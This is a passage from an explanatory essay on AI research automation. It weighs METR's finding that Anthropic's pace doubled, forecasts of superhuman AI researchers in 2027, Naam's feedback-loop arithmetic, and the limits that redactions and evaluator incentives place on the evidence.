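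He changed his mind only slightly about the second. A doubling that wasn't held back by limited computing power refutes economists who expected that limit to slow progress immediately, but the limit could still slow progress later. On the third, progress since 2024 was easier than he had expected, partly because of gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Overall, he became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He adds that sceptics who give AI little credit for the speed-up must then conclude that research effort produces better AI more readily than they thought.

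In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, who criticised forecasts that extrapolate from time horizons, estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of feedback loop, each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size, and the loop sustains itself only if that fraction is at least one. If the loop needs to be five times as strong, the fraction is a fifth, so one improvement leads to further gains of 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original improvement. If it needs to be ten times as strong, the total is 1.11 times. A loop this weak adds somewhat to the gains from each human discovery, but progress still depends on humans making those discoveries.

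Naam still expects very fast progress. He doubts there will be an explosion because he thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. In September he also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but that claim now needs revising because METR reported six weeks later that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The rest of his case still holds, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace while outside inputs such as chips and staff keep growing. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

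### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project drew a much stronger conclusion. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028, meaning AI better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They describe it as able to automate all white-collar work. Tadepalli calls this a prediction of superintelligence, but most people define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds the best experts, and AI only slightly better than them would meet the group's definition. The group's probability for superintelligence in the usual sense should therefore be lower, though it would presumably expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

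The forecast starts with a less demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters used several methods to estimate when this will happen, and they expect it during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
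| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each extra index point adds to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software feedback loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
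| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from Anthropic and would share any error in it. The group concedes that the staff's reports may be too high. But simple extrapolations leave out the further speed-up that automation should bring, which would make their predicted dates too late.

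The step to top-expert-dominating AI then has to happen quickly. If the superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving during 2027, a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 requires a 71% chance that the second follows the first in the few months that remain. The group treats this step as one more problem for AI research to solve, while Tadepalli expects it to depend on data from the rest of the world. METR's report, the biggest influence on the forecast, doesn't show who is right.

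Other people who take the report seriously give lower probabilities. Mowshowitz gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson and Naam disagree about whether it does.

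### Evidence that readers cannot inspect

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only list the kinds of material it had seen, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions make it especially hard to check the finding that nothing obvious will stop further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

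Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. This is plausible, but a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which is the case.

Anthropic could not redact METR's conclusions. METR controlled both its conclusions and its methods, and it could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. If Anthropic had been able to block a conclusion it disliked, the published one would be much weaker evidence, because readers wouldn't know whether METR had first reached a different one. Anthropic kept some control over the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities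 and safety, before METR had reached any view on that division.

Anthropic has incentives to report both a high and a low figure for how fast its models are improving. It was about to sell shares in what could be the biggest stock listing ever, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. A high figure also supports the call its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September for the industry to slow down. But a high figure brings the company closer to its own safety threshold and invites regulation. Because the incentives conflict, readers can't correct for bias by simply raising or lowering the number.

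METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR needs access to companies for future work and noted that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also exists to assess dangerous AI, so its work looks more important if AI is accelerating.

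Some of METR's behaviour is reassuring, because one wouldn't expect it from an evaluator trying to please its host. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and contradicted the impression left by the August one. According to Mowshowitz, it also hadn't expected much acceleration. However, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

As a rough example, suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if progress had doubled, and 30% of the time if the true multiple was nearer 1.3. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so someone who started at even odds would put the probability of a doubling at 73% after seeing the report. If worries about bias raise the 30% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the probability to 62%. Doubts about METR's independence should therefore weaken the evidence, but only extreme doubts would cancel it.

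How much someone should change their mind also depends on what they already believed. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a doubling was much more than he expected. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic itself had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been warning about the pace for months, and asks why outsiders hadn't treated those warnings as evidence of what the insiders were seeing. One reason is that the people who join such companies, and who speak up, tend to expect fast progress anyway. A finding from an outside group that looked at the same records and hadn't expected to find much is better evidence than another warning from an employee.

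### What companies could disclose

AI companies could publish some useful figures while revealing little else. Anthropic could report how fast its experimental compute has grown compared with its earlier trend, without disclosing the total or what the experiments were. If growth had doubled, that would strongly support Tadepalli's explanation, and if it had stayed on trend, METR's 80% would be easier to believe. Companies could also publish the wording and response rates of their staff surveys, and they could all ask the kind of question OpenAI asked, using the same older model for comparison. Anthropic's index, DeepMind's index and OpenAI's trade-offs currently measure different things, so nobody can tell how much of the companies' disagreement is real.

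More people could see the secret material without it becoming public. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to read METR's full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether METR's conclusion depends on METR's own judgement. Governments also have their own reason to want wider access. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a July 2025 expert workshop, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", even though the experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

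A technique that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, so Anthropic and METR could agree on a date for lifting each redaction. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of how a future model would perform, and forecasts like these are especially well suited to delayed release. Anthropic could leave them with an evaluator and let the evaluator release them once the model is out. Readers could then check how well Anthropic understands its own rate of progress.
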